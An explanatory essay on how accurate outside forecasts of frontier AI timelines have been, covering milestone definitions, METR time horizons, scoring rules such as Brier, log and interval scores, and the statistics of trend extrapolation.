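# How accurate outside forecasts of frontier AI timelines have been, and what knowledge they depend on

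## Who forecasts frontier AI, and what a timeline forecast says

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those their makers have not released. A timeline forecast is a prediction of when AI will reach a defined capability, called a milestone, and a careful forecast includes probabilities for the dates. Many of the people who publish these forecasts are outsiders, without access to the private information of the companies that build the systems. Comparing their forecasts takes some care, because the forecasters differ a good deal in what information they have, and two forecasts that name the same year often concern different events.

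### What each forecaster can see

Members of the public rely on the news and on released products. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts (mostly on world events), use the same public sources but have more practice at turning them into probabilities. Academic AI researchers have technical knowledge but rarely see a frontier model before its release. Some independent analysts are better connected, such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, some of them before release, and the AI Futures Project, a small group that works almost entirely on forecasting AI. Employees of the AI companies see unreleased models and internal results. Company leaders see the most, including budgets and plans, but they also have to persuade investors.

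People closer to frontier AI companies tend to forecast shorter timelines. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concludes that the people who know most about the technology seem to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soonest. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found a similar divide, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies.

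This may be because insiders have seen something that outsiders haven't, or because people who expect fast progress are the ones who take jobs at AI companies. Access to information can't be the whole explanation, though. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

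Whether a forecaster is an outsider is a matter of degree, and it can change over time. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post in 2021 about what AI would look like by 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, he could say little in public while he worked there, and in mid-2024 he left and founded the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the coming years, lists experience at OpenAI among its sources. Kokotajlo was an outsider again when it was published, but his inside knowledge was less than a year old.

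METR gained inside knowledge of Anthropic in 2026 without anyone changing jobs. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks investigating the company, using internal data and staff interviews. The published version of METR's report, released on November 5, omits the evidence for one important judgement, that changes in the growth of training compute do not explain Anthropic's recent speed-up. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027, and gave METR's report as the biggest single reason. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected such AI soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

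### Why one year is a poor summary

A forecaster who is uncertain when an event will happen spreads probability over many years. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. For AI milestones, the mode is usually earlier than the median, because the event can't happen before now but could take decades, which gives the distribution a long tail of later dates.

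Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts at practically all cognitive work shows how much a single year leaves out. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the peak was in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Both 2028 and 2030 are fair statistics of that distribution, but most people who hear either will take it to mean a date plus or minus a year.

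Newspapers made this kind of mistake in early 2026. The *AI 2027* scenario was named after the year its authors then considered most likely, and their medians were somewhat later. When the group published a new model, the *Guardian* and several other papers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his date back. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the papers had compared an old mode with the new model's output at median settings, and that those settings were a colleague's, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, but from 2028 to the end of 2030, not from 2027.

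Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development, so if governments or companies deliberately slowed it substantially, a late arrival would not prove the forecast wrong.

### The ladder of milestones

"Timelines" can refer to several things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time until someone builds a system with particular capabilities, the time until that system affects the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Most forecasts concern capabilities, and it helps to order these from least to most advanced.

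Benchmark scores are on the bottom rung. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematical problems. Forecasters can check a prediction of a year-end score soon after the year ends. But once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that top models score close to the maximum, researchers can no longer use it to tell a better model from a worse one. GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026, a little over a year after that tier was released.

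The next rung is the time horizon, which puts results on a scale of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, over a hundred of them, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple notation, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

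$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, which works out as $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. Since both figures come from one curve with two parameters, they are not independent measurements. An AI that improves only on the longest tasks can even end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) explained in a note on the limits of the measure.

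People often misread this number. It does not measure how long an AI can work unattended, because an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. It also does not carry over to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours at 50% success, a range in which METR regards its own task suite as unreliable. At 80% success, their horizons were about three hours.

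The more advanced milestones describe jobs instead of test scores. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once the company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human research team working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at practically every cognitive task.

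Forecasters use several terms for the most advanced AI. Surveys of AI researchers use "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical work, so it requires a wider range of abilities than most definitions of AGI. Anthropic uses "powerful AI" for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for long periods. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such AI to a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

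Small differences in wording change the answers substantially. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines.

As of December 2026, nobody can score forecasts of the most advanced milestones, except to mark as wrong those whose dates have already passed. Even when a milestone is reached, its arrival might be hard to date. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, whose edge hikers can see clearly from below, though once in the mist they can't say when they entered it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) deals with this by asking when more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists. The Automated Coder poses a different problem because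 its definition depends on what a company would prefer to do, which only the company knows.

Forecasters therefore try to predict later milestones from earlier ones. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive by asking what time horizon it would need and when AI would reach that horizon. METR's measurements help with the second question, but the answer to the first is largely a guess. The group's later model also requires a guess about how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. METR notes that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

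### Two forms of question and two ways to answer

Forecasters can be asked when AI will reach a given milestone or how capable it will be on a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel both kinds of question in April and May 2026. When asked when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, superforecasters gave a median answer of 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The three groups nearly agreed on what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, with medians of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively.

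These answers are hard to reconcile. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected it to slightly more than double in about eight months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median date was 2030. Perhaps many of them expected a slowdown after 2026, and group medians need not match any one person's view. But it seems at least as likely that people are more vaguely cautious when asked for a date than when asked for a number eight months away. Someone who read only one set of answers would get a quite different idea of what the panel believed from someone who read only the other.

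The dates that surveys produce also depend on how the question is framed. A survey can ask for the probability of an event by a given year, or for the year by which the event reaches a given probability. In principle, both sets of answers should fall on the same probability curve. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points to huge differences between the two in the 2023 survey of researchers. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the answers by 10 to 15 years, with the definition held constant.

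One of the two most important forecasting methods is extrapolation, which extends the measured rate of past progress beyond the last data point. 80,000 Hours, for example, extrapolates the 80% time horizon from three hours in September 2026 to about a month in 2028.

Interpolation means estimating what lies between two points that are known or assumed. For example, a forecaster is interpolating if they assume AI will be able to do month-long tasks in 2028 and estimate from that how capable it will be by mid-2027.

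Neither method requires a benchmark. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the previous 20 years, then calculated how long the rest would take at that rate. According to Epoch AI, he got timelines of a century or longer.

### What planners do with the dates

Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by US presidential terms. The distribution gives a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be planning for about a third of the possibilities. The distribution also affects how to divide effort between emergency measures, which are most useful if transformative AI arrives soon, and slower work such as founding a research field or training a generation of students,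 which helps only if it is years away.

Sarma and colleagues want planners to worry less about exact probabilities and to treat AI the way defence ministries treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. That seems right but incomplete, because someone still has to decide how many resources each scenario gets, and some of the options are expensive. Lifland and colleagues, for example, conclude from their 2027 forecast that the whole industry should pause. Waiting for more evidence could do great harm if their date is right, but so could a pause if the date is a decade too early.

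The RAND review also recommends that governments agree in advance on signs that would make them rethink, and suggests two: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI systems that do more than half of AI research. Outsiders could check for the first with a good enough set of tasks. The companies are best placed to track the second, and Sarma and colleagues expect outside observers inferring it from indirect signals to be far less reliable.

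## How a forecast is scored once the outcome is known

Scoring rules convert each stated probability and its outcome into a number, because a forecast that gives an event a 25% chance is not simply right or wrong. The average of these numbers over many questions gives some idea of who forecasts better.

### Scores for probabilities

The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, averaged over a person's forecasts. With $f_i$ for the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,

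$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Perfect foresight gives 0, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log score} = \ln p$$

Here a higher score is better, and the best possible score is 0. Statisticians also use scores where lower is better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, so it helps to check which convention applies to a given set of scores.

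Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 25% to the event that an AI passes some test by the end of the year.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Log score, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log score, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | −1.39 | 0.06 | −0.29 |

If the AI passes, both forecasters score badly, but the one who said 25% scores less badly. If it fails, the one who said 10% scores slightly better.

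The two rules differ most for extreme forecasts. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, bases its scores on the logarithm. According to its *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus limits these losses by accepting only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

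Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect to gain by stating anything other than what they believe. The Brier and log scores are both proper. A score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome is not, because it rewards exaggeration. Metaculus gives the example of a fair die, where the right forecast for a six is about 17%. Under this simpler score, a forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the 17% forecast averages −0.45, which is better than the −0.54 for the 5% forecast.

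### Calibration and ranges

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To check this, a grader groups the forecasts near 70%, counts how many came true, and does the same for the other probabilities.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore consider calibration together with sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. The goal is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

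Many AI forecasts are given as ranges, which can be checked by seeing whether the outcome falls inside. 80% ranges should contain the outcome four times out of five, but small samples don't reveal much. If only six of ten such ranges contain the outcome, the forecaster may just have been unlucky, because a perfectly calibrated one would do that badly or worse about one time in eight.

Counting hits also makes it tempting to give enormous ranges. The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend, adds a cost for width. Written so that lower is better, the score for a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$ is

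$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which the outcome misses the range})$$

For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 10 to the score. Say one forecaster expects a time horizon of 4 to 12 hours and another expects 2 to 40. If the outcome is 8 hours, they score 8 and 38. If it is 16 hours, the first scores 8 + 40 = 48 and the second still scores 38.

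A forecaster's score also depends on when the ranges are narrow. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods, and each method's ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time, as intended. The method with the narrowest ranges on average ranked only second on the interval score, because its ranges were narrowest when the outcome was least certain.

### What one missed forecast proves

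Half of a calibrated forecaster's median dates should pass without the event, so a single missed median is weak evidence against the forecaster. Log scores can measure the strength of that evidence. Gneiting and Raftery show that the difference between two forecasters' log scores equals the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence should multiply the odds that one forecaster's model is right rather than the other's.

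Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, another gave it 20%, and it didn't arrive by then. The first gave this outcome a 50% chance and the second gave it 80%, so the Bayes factor is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in favour of the second. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give the second about 62% of their trust and the first 38%, which falls well short of refuting the first. If the first forecaster had said 95%, the factor would have been 16. The stated confidence matters at least as much as the date, but newspaper accounts of failed predictions often leave it out.

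Luck affects scores considerably, even over many questions. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes simulated contests between a forecaster who always knows the true probability and one whose forecasts are off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster won about 24% of the 50-question contests. The simulation assumed that the questions were independent, but questions about AI usually aren't.

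### The pace multiplier and the choice of scale

A scenario usually describes one path rather than a spread of probabilities, so neither the Brier nor the log score applies to it directly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead used a pace multiplier, which is actual progress divided by the progress the scenario forecast for the same period. A value of 1 means progress matched the forecast pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. They then stretched the rest of the scenario's timeline to match the measured pace.

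Suppose a scenario has a time horizon rise from 2 to 16 hours in a year, and it reaches 8. The scenario called for three doublings and there were two. On a linear scale, the horizon rose by 6 hours out of a forecast 14:

$$\frac{\ln(8/2)}{\ln(16/2)} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{8-2}{16-2} = \frac{6}{14} \approx 0.43$$

If the same scenario has AI take over all coding 24 months after its start, the same data move that to 36 months on the doubling scale and 56 months on the linear scale.

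The grader should use the scale on which the scenario's forecast rises at a steady rate, and should choose it before seeing the results. If the scenario has the horizon double every four months, it passes 8 hours after eight months. The actual horizon took twelve months, so comparing the times also gives 8/12, or 0.67. This figure is still rough, because a factor-of-two error in measuring the final horizon could put the multiplier anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

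The starting value can matter as much as the scale. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey that asked for year-end scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best score was 55% when the survey opened, but soon rose to 71.7% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast was 88%, and the outcome was 80.9%. The actual gain was therefore 0.78 of the forecast gain if measured from 55%, but only 0.56 if measured from 71.7%.

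Equal gains in percentage score are not equal gains in ability. Scores rise slowly while nearly every problem on a benchmark is too hard for AI, quickly through the middle of the range, and slowly again near the top. If this S-shaped curve is logistic, each equal gain in ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, and a rise from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, so the two rises may reflect similar gains in ability, although one is two percentage points and the other ten. Low scores are also imprecise, since 2% on a 300-problem benchmark is only six correct answers.

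The choice of scoring scale also affects extrapolated dates. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds fitted a straight line to the forecasting scores of successive language models to estimate when they would match superforecasters. The estimate was March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using a rescaled version based on the square root of the Brier score, although the models' forecasts were the same.

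### A baseline to beat

A score means little without something to compare it with. Suppose the time horizon in the invented scenario had been doubling every six months before the scenario appeared. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of 8 hours for the end of the year, which was exactly right. A forecast of no change would have given 2 hours, which was too low by two doublings. The scenario missed by one doubling, so it was more accurate than the no-change forecast but less accurate than extending the trend.

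Weather researchers express such comparisons as a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{S_{\text{forecast}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A forecaster with a mean Brier score of 0.15, against 0.20 for the baseline, has a skill score of 0.25. A skill score of zero means the forecaster matched the baseline, and a negative score means they did worse.

These baselines are harder to beat than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in its 2022 tournament failed to beat either one, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For AI capabilities that double more than once a year, "no change" is easy to beat, so the trend is the more useful comparison. The grader has to choose the trend before the outcome is known,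 because afterward it is easy to find a stretch of data whose extension matches or misses the outcome.

Comparing a forecaster's hit rate with a coin flip is usually a mistake. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the coming year, got 48% of its 69 graded predictions fully right. The report argues against comparing this with 50%, because most of the predictions concerned things that rarely happen in a given year. That is correct, but without stated probabilities nobody can work out what hit rate a well-informed guesser would have had.

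The comparison also has to use the same questions. Lu (2025) warns in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, because some sets are harder than others.

### Forecasts that have not come due

About three years after its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. Graders can do little about this delay except avoid adding to it.

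The main risk comes from questions that can only resolve early in one direction. "Will AI do this before 2030?" can resolve yes in 2027, but it can't resolve no until 2030. An interim tally of resolved questions therefore includes events that have happened but omits those that never will, which inflates the scores of forecasters who gave high probabilities to everything. Metaculus addresses this by averaging each score over the question's full planned duration and counting zero for the time left after an early yes. Someone grading a published timeline could instead split it into yearly questions, such as what chance the forecaster gave to 2027 if the event hadn't happened by the end of 2026. Each year then produces a score whether or not the event occurs.

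Keeping unresolved claims in a separate category also helps. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It lists three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

Accuracy on questions that have resolved doesn't establish accuracy on those that haven't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it couldn't show whose views on those risks to believe. Sarma and colleagues write that someone may be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores but badly calibrated on AGI.

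### Questions that fail together

Twenty AI questions may contain little more information than two. If progress in general is slower than expected, scores in mathematics, coding and computer use will all tend to fall short together. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in its analysis are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent questions as

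$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9. A forecaster who did well on all twenty may have made one good guess about the overall pace.

Graders can allow for this by grouping related questions and giving each group a fixed weight. Metaculus reduces the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averages by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. This gives an overall pace of about 65%, compared with 75% for a plain average. The lower figure is probably the better guide to capabilities, but readers should see both. Even with grouping, independent evidence requires forecasts from several periods or about matters that don't all depend on the same trend.

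### Benchmarks and definitions that shift

When a benchmark saturates, forecasts about it become too easy to test forecasters' skill. Sarma and colleagues report that on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models clustered in the high 80s. Forecasters with very different views of AI could all have predicted the next year's score to within a few points. A grader can leave out such questions, or treat a score at the ceiling as showing only that ability is at least that high. The ceiling may also be lower than 100%. Together, all the models Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had solved 87% of its problems, just below the median forecast of 88% for a single model.

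A benchmark can also change or disappear before a forecast is scored. METR revised its set of tasks during the AI 2027 grading period, so Lifland and Kokotajlo had to adjust for this before comparing the forecast with the outcome. One question in the survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, leaving the question without an answer. Organisers should write down beforehand how they will handle such cases and report how many questions they voided, since otherwise it is tempting to void questions with embarrassing results.

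Vague terms need a similar decision in advance. The 2022 tournament settled what counts as AGI by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists by 2030. This makes the question easy to resolve, but it means forecasters are partly predicting Bostrom's opinion. A measurable stand-in needs no judge but may not track what people care about. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), for example, leaves open whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. A forecast of the time horizon can therefore be accurate even if the Automated Coder forecast based on it is badly wrong, so the two need to be graded separately.

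### Who grades, and which forecasts

Forecasters often grade their own forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for instance, graded a scenario they had helped to write. The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own predictions. Giving half credit for partial hits raises its score from 48% to 57%. The report tells readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, publishes a reason for every verdict and never edits the original wording of its predictions.

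They are also strict about dates, which matters more for timelines than for most forecasts. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They marked this wrong in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Without deadlines, a lenient grader could count this prediction as early but right, and could do the same for almost any prediction that AI will eventually do something. Publishing the evidence lets others check the grades, but it would be better if people with no stake in the result did the grading. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions compare the influential models' predictions with outcomes.

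The choice of forecasts can mislead even an impartial grader. A collection of famous failures, such as promises of human-level machines within a generation, shows that some confident people were wrong, but not how often forecasters are wrong, because nobody counted the forgettable predictions that came true. People's memories of their own records are not much more reliable. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra found that her registered forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She thought she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, but couldn't check because she hadn't registered clear predictions. The remedy for both problems is to record every forecast before the outcomes are known and then score all of them.

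Picking out successes also distorts the record. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a simple model with 100 questions to show that the winner of a large forecasting contest need not be among the best forecasters. Scores vary more for people who make bold errors, so with enough entrants a few of them will get lucky and finish above all the more accurate forecasters. Before trusting someone because they predicted the last few years of AI correctly, it helps to know how many others were making forecasts at the time and how the same person does on new questions.

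## Extrapolation and interpolation in theory

The simplest timeline forecast needs three numbers: how capable AI is now, how capable it has to be to reach the milestone, and how long its capability takes to double. If the doubling time stays constant,

$$\text{time to target} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{present level}}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. In September 2026 the best models had an 80% time horizon of about three hours. If a milestone requires a horizon of 96 hours, or twelve eight-hour working days, the horizon must grow 32-fold, which is five doublings. That takes 35 months at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, or 20 months at four months per doubling, which is closer to more recent estimates.

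An error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same percentage, while the effect of an error in the target is smaller when growth is fast. If the milestone requires ten times as much, 960 hours, the wait grows by 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at the faster pace and 23 months at the slower one.

### How errors grow with distance

The formula gives one date and no idea of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts should miss, using the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. In each period the logarithm changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next change starts from wherever the last one ended. The same model can describe AI capability, with $y$ for its base-2 logarithm:

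$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift in doublings per month, and the shocks $n_t$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$.

Fitting a straight line to the data assumes instead that measurements scatter around a fixed line, so the technology returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk the setback is permanent, so uncertainty keeps growing the further ahead one forecasts, even if the drift is known exactly. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range.

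In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift, by dividing the total change over the last $m$ months by $m$. A forecast $t$ months ahead can then go wrong in two ways. The shocks of those $t$ months add up, which contributes a variance of $s^2t$. The estimated drift is also off by an amount with variance $s^2/m$, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every month, which contributes $s^2t^2/m$. Together,

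$$\text{forecast variance} = s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

The two parts are equal when $t = m$. If a forecast reaches further ahead than its data reach back, uncertainty about the slope of the trend is therefore a larger source of error than future shocks.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond used past data on 53 technologies, taking six years at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew about as expected the further ahead the forecast, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as this formula implies, so error bands should be about 40% wider. A version of the model in which a good year tends to follow another good year matched the errors well. Estimating $s$ from the same data adds a further factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is only 1.1 for $m = 24$ but 2 for $m = 5$.

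Even a long, steady record leaves a lot of uncertainty about the future. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar module prices, which had fallen by about 10% a year. They still estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Their sample probably makes trend extrapolation look more accurate than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the available record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to drop. They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, which is a reason not to assume a small $s$ for AI.

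These results bear on whether forecasters should add time for unforeseen difficulties. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. In Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought that Kokotajlo's short timelines left too little room for it. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, and that nobody would halve the slope of Moore's law to allow for it. Farmer and Lafond's data mostly support Kokotajlo, since they found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, though beyond that progress tended to be slower than the trend. But most AGI forecasts are only partly trend extrapolation. Forecasters also have to imagine what happens between a high benchmark score and a machine that can do a whole job,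 and the law may well apply to that part.

Plotting progress against something other than time provides little check on a forecast based on time. Under Wright's law, costs fall with cumulative production rather than with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. If the same holds for AI, a forecaster who gets the same date by extrapolating capability against time and against computing power has weaker evidence for that date than it seems.

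### What a head start is worth

Suppose an outsider estimates the drift from the last 24 months of data. An insider has the same data and also knows how capable the best public model will be in, say, three months, because their company has already built and tested it.

For a forecast 12 months ahead, the outsider's variance is $s^2(12 + 144/24) = 18s^2$. The insider has only nine months left to extrapolate and 27 months of data, so the variance is $s^2(9 + 81/27) = 12s^2$. The width of an error band depends on the square root of the variance, and $\sqrt{12/18}$ is 0.82, so the insider's band is about 18% narrower. The same calculation for other distances gives:

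| Months ahead | Outsider's variance | Insider's variance | Insider's band is narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $7.5s^2$ | $3.3s^2$ | 33% |
| 12 | $18s^2$ | $12s^2$ | 18% |
| 24 | $48s^2$ | $37.3s^2$ | 12% |
| 60 | $210s^2$ | $177.3s^2$ | 8% |

Suppose $s$ is 0.3 doublings, an invented but reasonable figure. At 12 months, the outsider's 80% range runs from about a third of the central estimate to three times it, and the insider's from two fifths to two and a half times. At 60 months, the range extends by a factor of 48 in either direction for the outsider and 35 for the insider. Neither forecast would be much help to someone choosing between 2029 and 2033.

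The insider's long-range advantage comes largely from a better estimate of the trend. If the insider estimated the trend from only 24 months of data, the insider's band at 60 months would be just 4% narrower than the outsider's.

Knowing the trend would help far more. An insider who knew the true drift, as well as the state of things three months ahead, would have a variance of $57s^2$ at 60 months, against the outsider's $210s^2$, which makes the band 48% narrower. So the kind of private information insiders have matters a good deal. A test result from an unreleased model mostly improves next year's forecast, while evidence about how fast the company will improve its models over many years, if anyone has it, could improve the long-range forecast too.

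### When the trend itself changes

Most importantly, the model omits changes in the drift. The outsider in the example is uncertain about the drift only because 24 months of noisy data can't determine it precisely, and assumes it will stay the same. Suppose a forecaster expects a doubling every seven months, but the pace changes to one every four months on the day the forecast is published. After 35 months there will have been 8.75 doublings instead of five, and the forecast will be too low by a factor of 13.

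Farmer and Lafond's data include such breaks, so their forecast errors reflect the effects. They conclude that breaks in technology costs were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless. It is harder to say whether AI progress will be as predictable, partly because the record is so short. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies two kinks in AI's history, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and another in time horizons around 2024, when companies began letting models do more computation while answering.

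After a possible kink, forecasters must choose how much old data to keep. A shorter window picks up a new trend sooner but makes the estimate noisier. Going from 24 months of data to 12 raises the variance of a 60-month forecast from $210s^2$ to $360s^2$. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer windows, up to the 16 years they could test properly, which suggests keeping old data unless there is a good reason to think the process has changed. With AI there is often some reason to think so, but forecasters disagree about whether it is good enough.

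The pace could also change gradually. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months, five doublings take about 29 months instead of 35. That difference is hard to detect in noisy data, but forecasters who assume this acceleration get much earlier dates for distant milestones than those who assume a steady trend. If the acceleration continued, capability would become infinite after 70 months. Nobody means this literally, and the assumption has to fail before then. A shortage of chips or electricity, or a deliberate slowdown, would make doublings take longer instead.

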